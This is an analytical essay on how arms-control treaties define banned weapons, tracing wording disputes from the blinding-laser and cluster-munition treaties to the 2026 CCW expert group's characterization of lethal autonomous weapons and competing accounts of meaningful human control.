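The ICRC's draft opened with the sentence "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Because this rule named no device, a state could not evade it by redesigning a weapon. A second sentence forbade the use of laser weapons against people's eyesight. But several governments would not ban blinding without specifying the weapon, and the talks moved to a test based on what the weapon was designed to do. The United States, which had opposed any protocol as late as January 1995, proposed a ban on lasers "specifically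 designed" to cause permanent blindness.

The delegates then disagreed about the meaning of "specifically". The Americans meant it to cover a laser for which blinding was only one function among several. The French took it to mean "exclusively", which would have recreated the "sole object" clause, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate urged them to put the American explanation into the text. The final wording, in Legal Tools' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), covers lasers specifically designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". If delegates in 1925 had discussed the meaning of "other" and "similaires" in the same way, they might have prevented decades of dispute over tear gas.

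The "Portable Laser Disturber", which the Chinese company Norinco advertised in the spring of 1995, shows how much the change mattered. Its leaflet described injuring or dazzling the eyes of enemy soldiers as "one of its major applications" and added that it could also damage electronic sensors. A "sole object" clause would not have covered the weapon, because it could also be used against sensors. Under "primarily", lawyers could have argued about which function was the main one. Protocol IV prohibits the weapon if the eye injuries it was designed to cause are permanent.

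The Laser Countermeasure System, an American device mounted on an M16 rifle, was a harder case. Its stated purpose was to detect and jam enemy optics, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. A maker who never lists blinding as a function can claim that the weapon was not "specifically designed" to blind, much as the maker of a phosphorus shell can say it is meant to produce smoke. The US Army cancelled the system in October 1995, so no one had to test that argument.

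Article 3 raises a related problem, because it exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that this does not excuse firing at a soldier who is looking through binoculars, because the beam passes through the binoculars without damaging them and blinds the soldier directly. That is surely the better reading, though the protocol could have made it explicit.

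The negotiators also defined blindness numerically, as eyesight worse than 20/200, which means a person cannot see at 20 feet what a normal eye sees at 200. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, told them that this scale measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it too. The final text combines the figure with a description of seriously disabling loss of sight.

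Doswald-Beck called the ban on blinding lasers the first since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. That may be wrong, since the CIA reported that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 eye casualties among Iranian soldiers in the 1980s. Since the ban, no government has admitted to using a laser to blind people permanently. The ban's wording only partly explains this, because no army had come to depend on these weapons and the two countries closest to selling them had agreed to the ban.

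### Five conditions for an exception: cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Governments discussed these weapons within the CCW. Its expert group received the ICRC's *Excerpts from the Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007) after a conference in Montreux. A group of states led by Norway then negotiated a ban outside the CCW and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

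The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers munitions designed to release explosive submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms". It excludes a weapon only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Requiring a weapon to meet every condition makes a ban easier to evade, as with the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases, but it makes an exception harder to use.

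The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads that use sensors to search for vehicles and are supposed to destroy or disable themselves if they find none. The bomb is illegal for parties to the Convention because it has too many warheads and each is too light, though its maker could fairly say that the design addressed the drafters' worries about indiscriminate scattering and unexploded bombs. After Saudi-led forces used the bomb in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads, which suggests that the drafters were right not to rely on a self-destruct mechanism alone.

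The United States preferred a single rule that no more than one per cent of submunitions should remain unexploded. A failure rate depends on who runs the tests and where, although limiting it seems closer to the aim of protecting civilians. The makers of the M85 submunition claimed a rate of about one per cent, but clearance workers found that roughly ten per cent had failed in southern Lebanon in 2006. Anyone can count and weigh submunitions without trusting the manufacturer.

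A weapon that barely meets the exception, with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms each, is still roughly what the drafters wanted armies to buy, because it has only a few heavy submunitions that seek single targets and switch themselves off. The 400-gram limit had no such advantage, because a 401-gram shell is no more humane than a 399-gram one. As a side effect, the cluster exception encourages designers to build submunitions that find their own targets, the ability that worries critics of autonomous weapons.

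No party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions is known to have used these weapons since the treaty came into force in 2010. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania withdrew in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

### Why drafters write exceptions at all

Weapons bans need exceptions to protect some legitimate uses. Water companies need chlorine, and armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. In the laser talks, Britain warned that the first draft would force it to restrict ordinary lasers, making other weapons less accurate, and inaccurate bombs kill more bystanders. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the people who would be blinded before they worried about soldiers facing war crimes charges. Both had a point, and the final text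 allows rangefinders but requires states to take precautions against blinding people.

Exceptions also make states more willing to sign treaties. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quoted the American delegate Michael Matheson as saying in January 1995 that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". The United States changed its position once a ban could exempt those lasers. The exception in the cluster munitions treaty likewise allowed Germany, France and Sweden to join while their industries kept making artillery shells that each carry two target-seeking submunitions.

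A compromise can concede too much. States that wanted a complete ban on incendiary weapons settled for Protocol III because the Cold War made a ban impossible. When the United States joined in 2009, it still reserved the right to drop incendiaries on military targets among civilians if it judged that this would cause less harm than other weapons. The cluster exception avoided this problem because its conditions describe a less dangerous weapon, whereas the smoke exclusion in Protocol III applies however the shell is used.

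| Treaty | Wording | Kind of test | Known evasion | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | "projectiles the sole object of which" is to spread gas | Delivery and purpose | Release gas from cylinders; add explosive to the shell | Failed within sixteen years |
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that explodes | Measurement | Build a slightly heavier shell | Armies ignore the figure; a narrower ban on bullets that explode in the body survives |
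| CCW Protocol III, 1980 | "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people | Design | Burn people with smoke shells; fire from the ground | White phosphorus in at least eight conflicts, partly by states that never joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" | Capability, with exceptions by purpose | Claim a peaceful or police purpose; deny the attack | Parties destroyed all declared stocks; gas attacks in Syria and Ukraine |
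| CCW Protocol IV, 1995 | "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" | Design, covering secondary functions | Leave blinding off the list of functions; claim to aim at optics | No government admits using a laser to blind people permanently |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms", unless five conditions are met | Design and measurement, with a conditional exception | Build to the edge of the exception | No known use by parties; heavy use by states outside |

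## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomy is harder to pin down than a shell's weight or its number of submunitions because it describes how a weapon works, and the same drone can gain or lose it by changing its software. When the CCW's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, they disagreed about which machines they meant. Some definitions included guns that navies had used since 1980, while others described machines that nobody had built.

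The definition of an autonomous weapon sets the scope of every other rule in a future instrument, so even a strict rule on human control would not apply to a weapon that falls outside the definition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the Group's last session, calls the draft definition the foundation for all the later provisions and urges governments not to narrow it.

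### Four places to draw the line

Britain used the most demanding definition. The 2017 edition of the Ministry of Defence's doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher-level intent" and decide what to do based on it. A missile that searches for radars does not understand the purpose of destroying them, so under this definition it was only "automated". The government could therefore promise not to build fully autonomous weapons and still buy weapons that find their own targets. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the definition was out of step with those of other governments.

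That month Britain used a similar idea at the GGE, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) by Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter. Britain argued that Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, could detect a target from parameters that people had set but could not select one by its own reasoning. By 2022 Britain had changed its approach. It joined the United States and four other countries in a paper that described autonomous weapons by their functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

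China's definition was narrow for a different reason. Its working paper of April 2018 listed five basic characteristics of LAWS: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, impossibility of termination once the weapon has started, indiscriminate effect, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently had to have all five to count, so a maker could avoid the definition by fitting an off switch, much as one could avoid the 1899 gas declaration by adding explosive to the shell. A ban on such weapons would also have restricted states little, because IHL already forbids indiscriminate ones. That month China said it favoured banning the use of LAWS. In 2022 it reused the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and said that people could suspend "acceptable" ones at any time.

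The most influential definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a survey of national definitions, traces the most common wording to that directive. The directive was revised in January 2023, and Sari still cited that version as current in August 2026. Under the revised version, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further intervention by "an operator". The 2012 version said "a human operator", but dropping "human" changed nothing because the directive defines an operator as a person. The test is what the weapon can do, so a weapon is autonomous even if somebody is watching it and could stop it.

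The directive also defines "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are generally exempt from the senior review that new autonomous weapons need. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the definition depends on intended use rather than capability, a missile able to pick its own targets might qualify if its users plan to choose its target for it. The definition also sets no limit on the size of a group, so an operator can select the tank battalion behind a ridge without choosing any particular tank.

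The ICRC used the broadest definition. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight and communications, and most of this automation raises no legal or ethical concern. In 2014 the ICRC therefore proposed concentrating on "critical functions", meaning those that lead to the use of force. Its 2015 definition covered any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, and attacking included destroying objects as well as killing people. The definition did not require a weapon to understand anything, to be lethal or to be impossible to stop.

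Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but the ICRC wants to prohibit only the autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Governments that own such guns have more reason to worry, because a definition written for restrictions could later be used in a ban. Under the British or Chinese definition of 2018, a government could have accepted a complete ban without giving up any weapons.

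### How the Group's wording changed

The table shows the Group's wording from its first agreed conclusion, in 2019, to the September 2026 report. Most of the intermediate versions come from Sari's history.

| Date | Functions of the system | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | "identification, selection or engagement" | Any one function is enough |
| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage" | Also covers systems that "support" these tasks |
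| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Drops "support"; refers to an "integrated combination" of weapons and components |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Defines "lethal" as able to cause death |
| 5 September 2025 | "identify, select and engage" | Defines identification; no longer defines "lethal" |
| 18 December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage" | Drops the definition of identification; adds "functionally" to "integrated" |
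| 5 June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage" | Excludes systems when people determine the "specific target or group of targets" |
| 4 September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" | "Capable of" replaces "can"; "operating together" replaces "functionally integrated" |

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterized a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technological components. The combination had to be able to identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening as it did so. Under Note A, a system still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. Under Note B, it still counted if it was used only to injure people or damage objects. Note C allowed for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of system.

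Paragraph 25 of the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, kept this structure but changed much of the wording. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the paragraph's main sentence, which now defines a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in an engagement that "results in loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Subparagraphs (a), (b) and (c) replaced the three notes.

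### "Operating together"

An autonomous weapon can consist of several machines. If a drone carries the explosive and a ground station runs the software that finds targets, the maker could claim that neither is an autonomous weapon, because the drone cannot find targets and the station cannot fire. The word "combination" in the definition rules out that claim, much as the words "together or separately" in the Chemical Weapons Convention cover poison and shells stored apart.

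Until the Group's last week, the draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Mexico valued the phrase because it made clear that the parts need not be in one machine. Sari also reads it as a limit. If a missile battery receives data from a weather station but can fire without it, the station would not be part of the weapon. Under that limit, a government could build a drone barely able to find targets on its own, connect it to a network that in practice found nearly all of them, and argue that the network was not part of the weapon because the drone could work without it.

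On 31 August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed the wording to the simpler "operate together". He said this conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood differently, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a modern military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a second may confirm what it is, and a launcher elsewhere may fire, with the roles changing from attack to attack. These machines operate together, but nobody designed them as one weapon, and it may be impossible to say beforehand which of them make up the LAWS.

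The new wording is harder to evade by splitting a weapon into parts, but it is less clear. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems, which propose targets to people, when they only supply information to a LAWS, but the words "operating together" do not clearly exclude them. A government accused of using an unreviewed weapon could also reply that the combination had existed for only a few minutes, so there had been nothing to review.

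### "Identifying, selecting, and engaging"

People and machines usually share the work of targeting. If a definition requires the machine to perform every function, a government can give one function to a person and claim that the definition doesn't cover the weapon. If any one function is enough, the definition may cover ordinary guided missiles. The Group alternated between these positions. In 2025 some delegations cited the 2019 conclusion to support joining the functions with "and", although that conclusion used "or".

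In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations preferred the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate stages, and that merging them could make it harder to distinguish LAWS from other weapons. The ICRC, whose own 2015 definition had put identification inside selection, now proposed restoring the word and defining it as scanning an area for potential targets and matching a person or object against a target profile fixed in advance. The December draft included "identify" without the ICRC's definition.

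As a result, "identify" has no settled meaning. Sari found five in the Group's debates:

- detecting that an object is there at all;
- recognising the one target that somebody chose beforehand;
- matching an object against a stored profile;
- drawing up that profile before launch;
- judging that an object is a lawful target.

A government that wants to keep its weapon outside the definition can choose whichever meaning of "identify" suits it. It might say that its lawyers identified the targets when they decided that enemy rocket launchers were lawful targets, and that the weapon only finds them. Or it might say that the engineers identified them when they wrote the target profile. Subparagraph (a) largely blocks both arguments, because its first sentence keeps a system within the characterization even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

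In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published a week before the final session, Sari went further and urged the Group to drop "identify" and return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. He argued that identifying and selecting targets both involve many steps, some of which people always perform, so no weapon does either entirely by itself. Supporters of the three verbs said that the longer wording reflects the military targeting process more accurately and fits better with the principle of distinction. That may be a good reason to use it in a training manual, but in a definition every verb joined by "and" adds a condition that a weapon can fail to meet, so the shorter version is safer.

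### "Without intervention"

Paragraph 25 does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. Suppose a screen shows an operator a new target every few seconds and the operator presses "approve" each time. A person has then intervened in every attack, though the machine has made nearly all the decisions. Sari notes that some targeting software already reduces the operator's role to little more than confirmation.

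The word "capable" makes this evasion harder. A weapon that could carry out the attack with the approval step switched off is capable of attacking without intervention, even if a person now approves each attack. The maker could respond by making the approval step impossible to remove, which would be a real improvement. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the maker left out the ability to attack without approval or only locked it, and a software update can unlock a locked function.

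The final wording also specifies a human being "operating the system". An officer who approved the mission the day before is not operating the system when it attacks, so that approval should not count as intervention. The person at the screen probably counts as operating it. How much that person has to know and decide is a question for the rules on human control.

### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" is in the Group's title, and some delegations would accept the paragraph only if it referred to lethal force. Others thought the word did not belong in a weapons rule. Panama's delegate pointed out that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects their property too. She asked whether an autonomous weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would fall outside the text.

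If "lethal" described each attack, it would open a large loophole, because a government could say that its drone attacks vehicles or radars and that the deaths of the people inside are incidental. The Group addressed this in subparagraph (b), which keeps a system that can kill within the characterization even when somebody uses it only to wound people or destroy objects. South Korea and Australia argued that a reference to lethal force in the main sentence would not change this. New Zealand thought the reference would work only if the Group also stated that "lethal" described what the weapon could do, not the result of each use.

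The final text excludes only the few weapons that cannot kill. The most worrying exception for drafters is an autonomous drone that drops tear gas grenades. Its maker could argue that tear gas does not kill, even if riflemen then shoot the soldiers it drives out of their trench. The Chemical Weapons Convention would forbid this use, but the rules for LAWS arguably would not apply to the drone.

### "A specific group of targets"

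The weakest part of paragraph 25 is an exception that the chair added in March 2026, after some delegations warned that the characterization might cover homing missiles, which steer themselves to their targets after launch. In the June version, a system is not a LAWS when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". This makes sense for a missile that a pilot fires at one ship, but it is harder to apply to a group, because the machine may have to work out which objects belong to the group.

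In August the chair proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Bangladesh and several others wanted "group of specific targets", which would require a person to have chosen every member. Bangladesh warned that the chair's phrase could let a system identify individual targets within a broader category. The chair said he had deliberately rejected the alternative because it would treat each member as an individual target, making the word "group" superfluous. Mexico offered to delete "group of" altogether, so that the exception would apply only to a "specific target or targets".

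A commander might pick out a company of ten armoured vehicles in a wood and send a swarm of drones after it. By the time the drones arrive, four of the vehicles have left, and six from another unit, two of them ambulances, have taken their place. The commander chose the group, but the drones' software determines which vehicles are in it. Most critics of autonomous weapons want people to make that decision, yet under the chair's wording the drones may not count as LAWS. Mexico's version would have avoided this problem, but it would also have classed more of the weapons armies already own as LAWS, because armies often attack a formation without picking out each vehicle.

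The exception becomes wider as more time passes between a person's choice of target and the attack. Ireland, supporting a proposal from Brazil, argued that a person's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. A weapon might lie dormant for weeks after someone chose its targets. The chair called this the "temporal concern" and added a reference to the moment of engagement to the 31 August draft.

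### What the chair put on record

On 4 September, a few hours before the Group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out what he called the understandings on which it had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The characterization does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, and the Group had considered proposals to include such criteria without adopting them.

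He also explained that, under the exception, a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a category or class of targets and the system selects which objects to attack, it remains a LAWS.

The point about purpose is valuable because purpose and design tests have failed before. Such a test leaves white phosphorus smoke shells outside the protocol on incendiary weapons. On 31 August India had proposed changing "can" to "designed to", and Ireland had objected that this would create another loophole. Under India's wording, a government could have avoided the definition by describing a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft that happened to be able to attack. After the chair's statement, it will be hard to claim that the Group left the question open.

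His explanation of groups helps less. It rules out treating "all enemy tanks" as a specific group, which was the broadest evasion available. But his example, a formation that the personnel have identified, fits the armoured company in the wood. He also specifies who must determine the targets, but not when they must do so.

The Group's report is not a treaty, so the legal value of the chair's statement depends on what governments do next. If a future protocol copied paragraph 25, the statement would become part of the negotiating record, which Article 32 of the Vienna Convention allows as a secondary guide to meaning. It would only confirm the clear meaning of "capable of", but it could settle the meaning of "specific group of targets", which the text leaves vague. The record that the Group considered wordings based on design and purpose and did not adopt them may be even more useful, because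 it is hard to read into a treaty a limit that its negotiators rejected.

The statement would carry more weight if it formed part of the treaty's context under Article 31. That would require an agreement among all the parties in connection with the treaty's conclusion, or a statement by some of them that the others accepted as related to it. A remark by the chair of an expert group, made before negotiations began, is neither. The countries that drafted the 1976 treaty against using the environment as a weapon handled this better by agreeing on written explanations of its main terms and sending them to the UN General Assembly with the draft. One explanation defined "long-lasting" as a period of months, or about a season.

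After in den Bosch read out the understandings, he offered delegations the floor. Only Türkiye took it, and it did not dispute his account. His supporters can cite this lack of objection, but delegates who want to finish a report by the end of the day may let a statement pass without agreeing to it, especially if they regard the text as provisional. Even express agreement may not last. In 1930 France and ten other governments told Britain that they shared its view that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, but forty years later Britain itself exempted the tear gas CS.

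Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcript, which garbles the chair's remarks on subparagraph (b) and carries a notice that it is not an official record. A lawyer who wanted to rely on the chair's exact words would need a better source.

### Consensus without agreement

In his *EJIL: Talk!* article, subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", Sari says the characterization describes autonomous weapons in detail but leaves open important questions that will probably return in any negotiations. He criticises the loose phrase "operating together" and the breadth of the capability test. Read literally, the test might make a radar or a data-processing centre part of a LAWS merely because it *could* contribute to finding a target. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, might then oblige governments to review equipment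 that is not a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a mistake, but he says it is unclear whether the Group intended it.

His criticism is fair. Most of the problems in the history of gas came from definitions that were too narrow, but a definition that is too wide can also fail, because governments stop taking it literally, as they did with the 400-gram limit on explosive projectiles. Each government can then decide differently which radars and computers count. Requiring that a component be necessary for the system to find or attack its targets would reduce the problem, though a maker could still get around this by building in a feeble backup.

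The agreement also shows that governments could tolerate the text, but they might not sign a treaty containing it, because words that do not bind them are easier to accept. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Portugal's delegate reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty and said that this gave them more flexibility. France made a similar point. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that paragraph 25 is only descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings, and asked for that to go on record.

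According to the United Nations transcript, when the chair presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the final report as an incomplete reflection of the talks' progress but a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

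Ireland gave the best answer to those who wanted something more exact. Its delegate said it was futile to look for a watertight characterization before negotiations, and doubted that one existed. The remaining differences are also much smaller than they were. In 2018 China described LAWS as weapons that nobody could switch off, and Britain doubted that Phalanx selected its targets. Eight years later both agreed on the substance, accepting a non-binding text under which a weapon can meet the definition even if it has an off switch or lacks understanding.

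The next dispute will most likely be about defensive weapons. Czechia asked the Group to avoid any reading that would automatically include air and missile defences, or systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, because these must react very quickly. Paragraph 25 covers such weapons whenever they can choose and attack targets without an operator and could kill someone in doing so. Treaty drafters may well want to exempt them, with good reason. But a gun that protects a ship from missiles can also fire on a small boat, and exempting "defensive" systems as such would bring back the purpose test that the Group declined to adopt.

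## What "human control" is taken to require

Meeting the characterization in paragraph 25 does not make a weapon unlawful. It only makes the weapon subject to the other elements of the September 2026 report. The most disputed of these concerns how much people must know, decide and be able to change when a machine applies force. Russia, which opposes new rules, and Austria, which wants a treaty, agree that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, which is possible because they mean different things by "control".

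One case helps compare the proposals. Software searches video from a drone, finds a truck and shows it to an operator with the label "rocket launcher". The operator has ten seconds to approve or reject a strike and has approved 200 since the shift began. A person decides on every attack but has no time to find out whether the truck belongs to a farmer. Paragraph 25 probably covers the system if it can also fire with the approval step switched off.

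### "Meaningful" control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In April 2013 the British government was assuring people that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group replied that this promise meant little without an explanation of what counted as control. It called for a legal duty to keep "individual attacks" under meaningful human control.

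In Article 36's wording, "individual" matters as much as "meaningful". A commander who sends a weapon to search a province for targets for a month makes one decision, but the weapon may strike hundreds of times, so that decision is not enough under this wording. A government could still evade the rule by calling the whole month a single attack, because IHL does not specify how large an attack can be.

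In a memorandum to CCW delegates that November, Article 36 set out three conditions. The people planning and launching an attack must have adequate information, including why the system proposed a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

The operator with ten seconds clearly meets only the condition about positive action. The label on the screen gives the software's conclusion without its reasons. A court could hold the operator accountable, but it would be punishing someone for a mistake that nobody could have caught in that time. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that Article 36 helped to found, still links accountability to control. It told the GGE in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility can be meaningful only if human control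 is meaningful too.

Heather Roff, an American political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. The second premise comes close to describing the operator with ten seconds to respond.

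Roff and Moyes then listed what control requires: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement and action; and accountability. They applied these requirements from a weapon's design through to the investigation after its use. The list shows why the approvals are inadequate, but it does not specify how much time would be adequate. Moyes accepted that the word "meaningful" settled little, since "appropriate" or "effective" control would raise the same question.

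### The comparison with older weapons

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worried that campaigners were comparing autonomous weapons with an idealised past. Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later ran the office responsible for revising it.

Soldiers have long fired at things they cannot see. An artillery crew relies on coordinates from somebody else, and a fighter pilot may launch a missile at a symbol on a radar screen. A standard of human control that ruled out these practices would condemn much of ordinary warfare, and governments would ignore it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore proposed three components of human control that existing weapons can meet. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information to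 ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators are properly trained.

By this standard, ten seconds might be enough. The label "rocket launcher" is not obviously worse than the pilot's radar symbol. A quick approval can be informed if engineers have tested the software on the trucks of that region and the operator knows how often it errs and where civilians are. If nobody has tested it there, the operator is guessing. Even if 95 per cent of the software's proposals are correct, about ten of the 200 strikes will hit the wrong thing unless the operator catches the errors. The standard is sensible, but outsiders can rarely apply it because armies keep their test records secret.

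Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement that has continued in the Geneva talks ever since. Some people see meaningful human control as a way of complying with existing international humanitarian law, while others want it as a separate principle alongside distinction and proportionality. If it only restates existing law, a weapon that satisfies that law needs no further human involvement.

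### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, focused less on the person operating the weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it responds to reasons and they have made the process behind it their own.

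They called their first condition tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander wants to spare hospitals, for example, the weapon meets this condition only if it would hold its fire when the rocket launcher drives into a hospital yard. The second condition, tracing, connects the outcome to a person. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and recognise that others could rightly blame them for those effects.

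On this account, the 200 approvals are almost no evidence of human control. If the software cannot tell a launcher in a field from one beside a clinic, and the operator has no time to look, the system fails the tracking condition even though a human authorised every strike. The operator may also fail the tracing condition by not understanding the software. But a commander who knew its error rate and still set the ten-second limit could satisfy the tracing condition, and would then bear the blame. This improves on a rule that requires only that somebody press a button, because it stops senior officers from shifting the blame to junior ones.

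The theory also poses a problem for people who want a human decision in each attack. A weapon with no operator could satisfy both conditions if it responded to the right reasons and somebody understood it well enough. A government could argue that its software detects ambulances more reliably than an exhausted sergeant does. That might be true in some settings, but the government would have to show how the weapon behaves in situations its engineers did not foresee. The two conditions explain well what is wrong with token approval, but they would be hard to apply as treaty language because "relevant moral reasons" is at least as open to dispute as "meaningful".

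### Limits on targets, time, area and scale

Drafters can limit what the machine may do instead of defining the right state of mind. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, takes this approach and groups the practical elements of control into three sets of measures. Armies can limit the weapon itself, by restricting its types of target, operating time and area, and by fitting ways to shut it down. They can control the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They can also have people supervise the weapon and step in.

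These measures work because they make the result easier to foresee. An officer who sends a weapon to look for warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour can judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful. Nobody can judge that for a city over a month, because people and vehicles will have moved many times. Orders and electronic logs also record the area and duration of a mission, so an investigator can check them afterwards.

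The GGE partly took up this approach in its 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The ICRC wants a stricter limit on targets, and in an August 2026 working paper it asked the GGE to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers, perhaps before the weapon strikes.

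For an operator with ten seconds to decide, limits on where the weapon is used and what it targets matter more than extra time. In an empty desert, with software that looks only for rocket launchers, ten seconds may be plenty. In a crowded town, a full minute might not be enough to make sure the target isn't a farmer's truck. But limits need figures, or at least a purpose, to have any effect. Otherwise, an army could meet a requirement for a geographical limit by restricting its weapon to 10,000 square kilometres.

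### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the GGE, the American government explained that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, between land and sea, and even between functions of the same weapon, because a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

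Control usually means being able to affect events as they happen, whereas an officer can exercise judgement once, by deciding that a weapon suits a mission, and then have no influence over what it does. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch, like many missiles already in service, can therefore meet the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Beyond its best-known phrase, the directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. Weapons that cannot do so must stop or request more human input. Trained operators must also be able to understand the screens. These requirements resemble the limits that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed, but the directive leaves each commander to choose the time and area.

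The operator with ten seconds almost certainly meets the American standard. The system is "designed to allow" judgement, since the operator could reject a target, and the directive does not require a pace that leaves time for it. A commander could also say that the important judgement came earlier, when staff approved rocket launchers as a class of target. And because a person selects each target, the system may qualify as semi-autonomous, which usually exempts it from the senior review.

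### Human control in company contracts

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had a dispute over the same words. The department wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The department refused the exceptions and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court.

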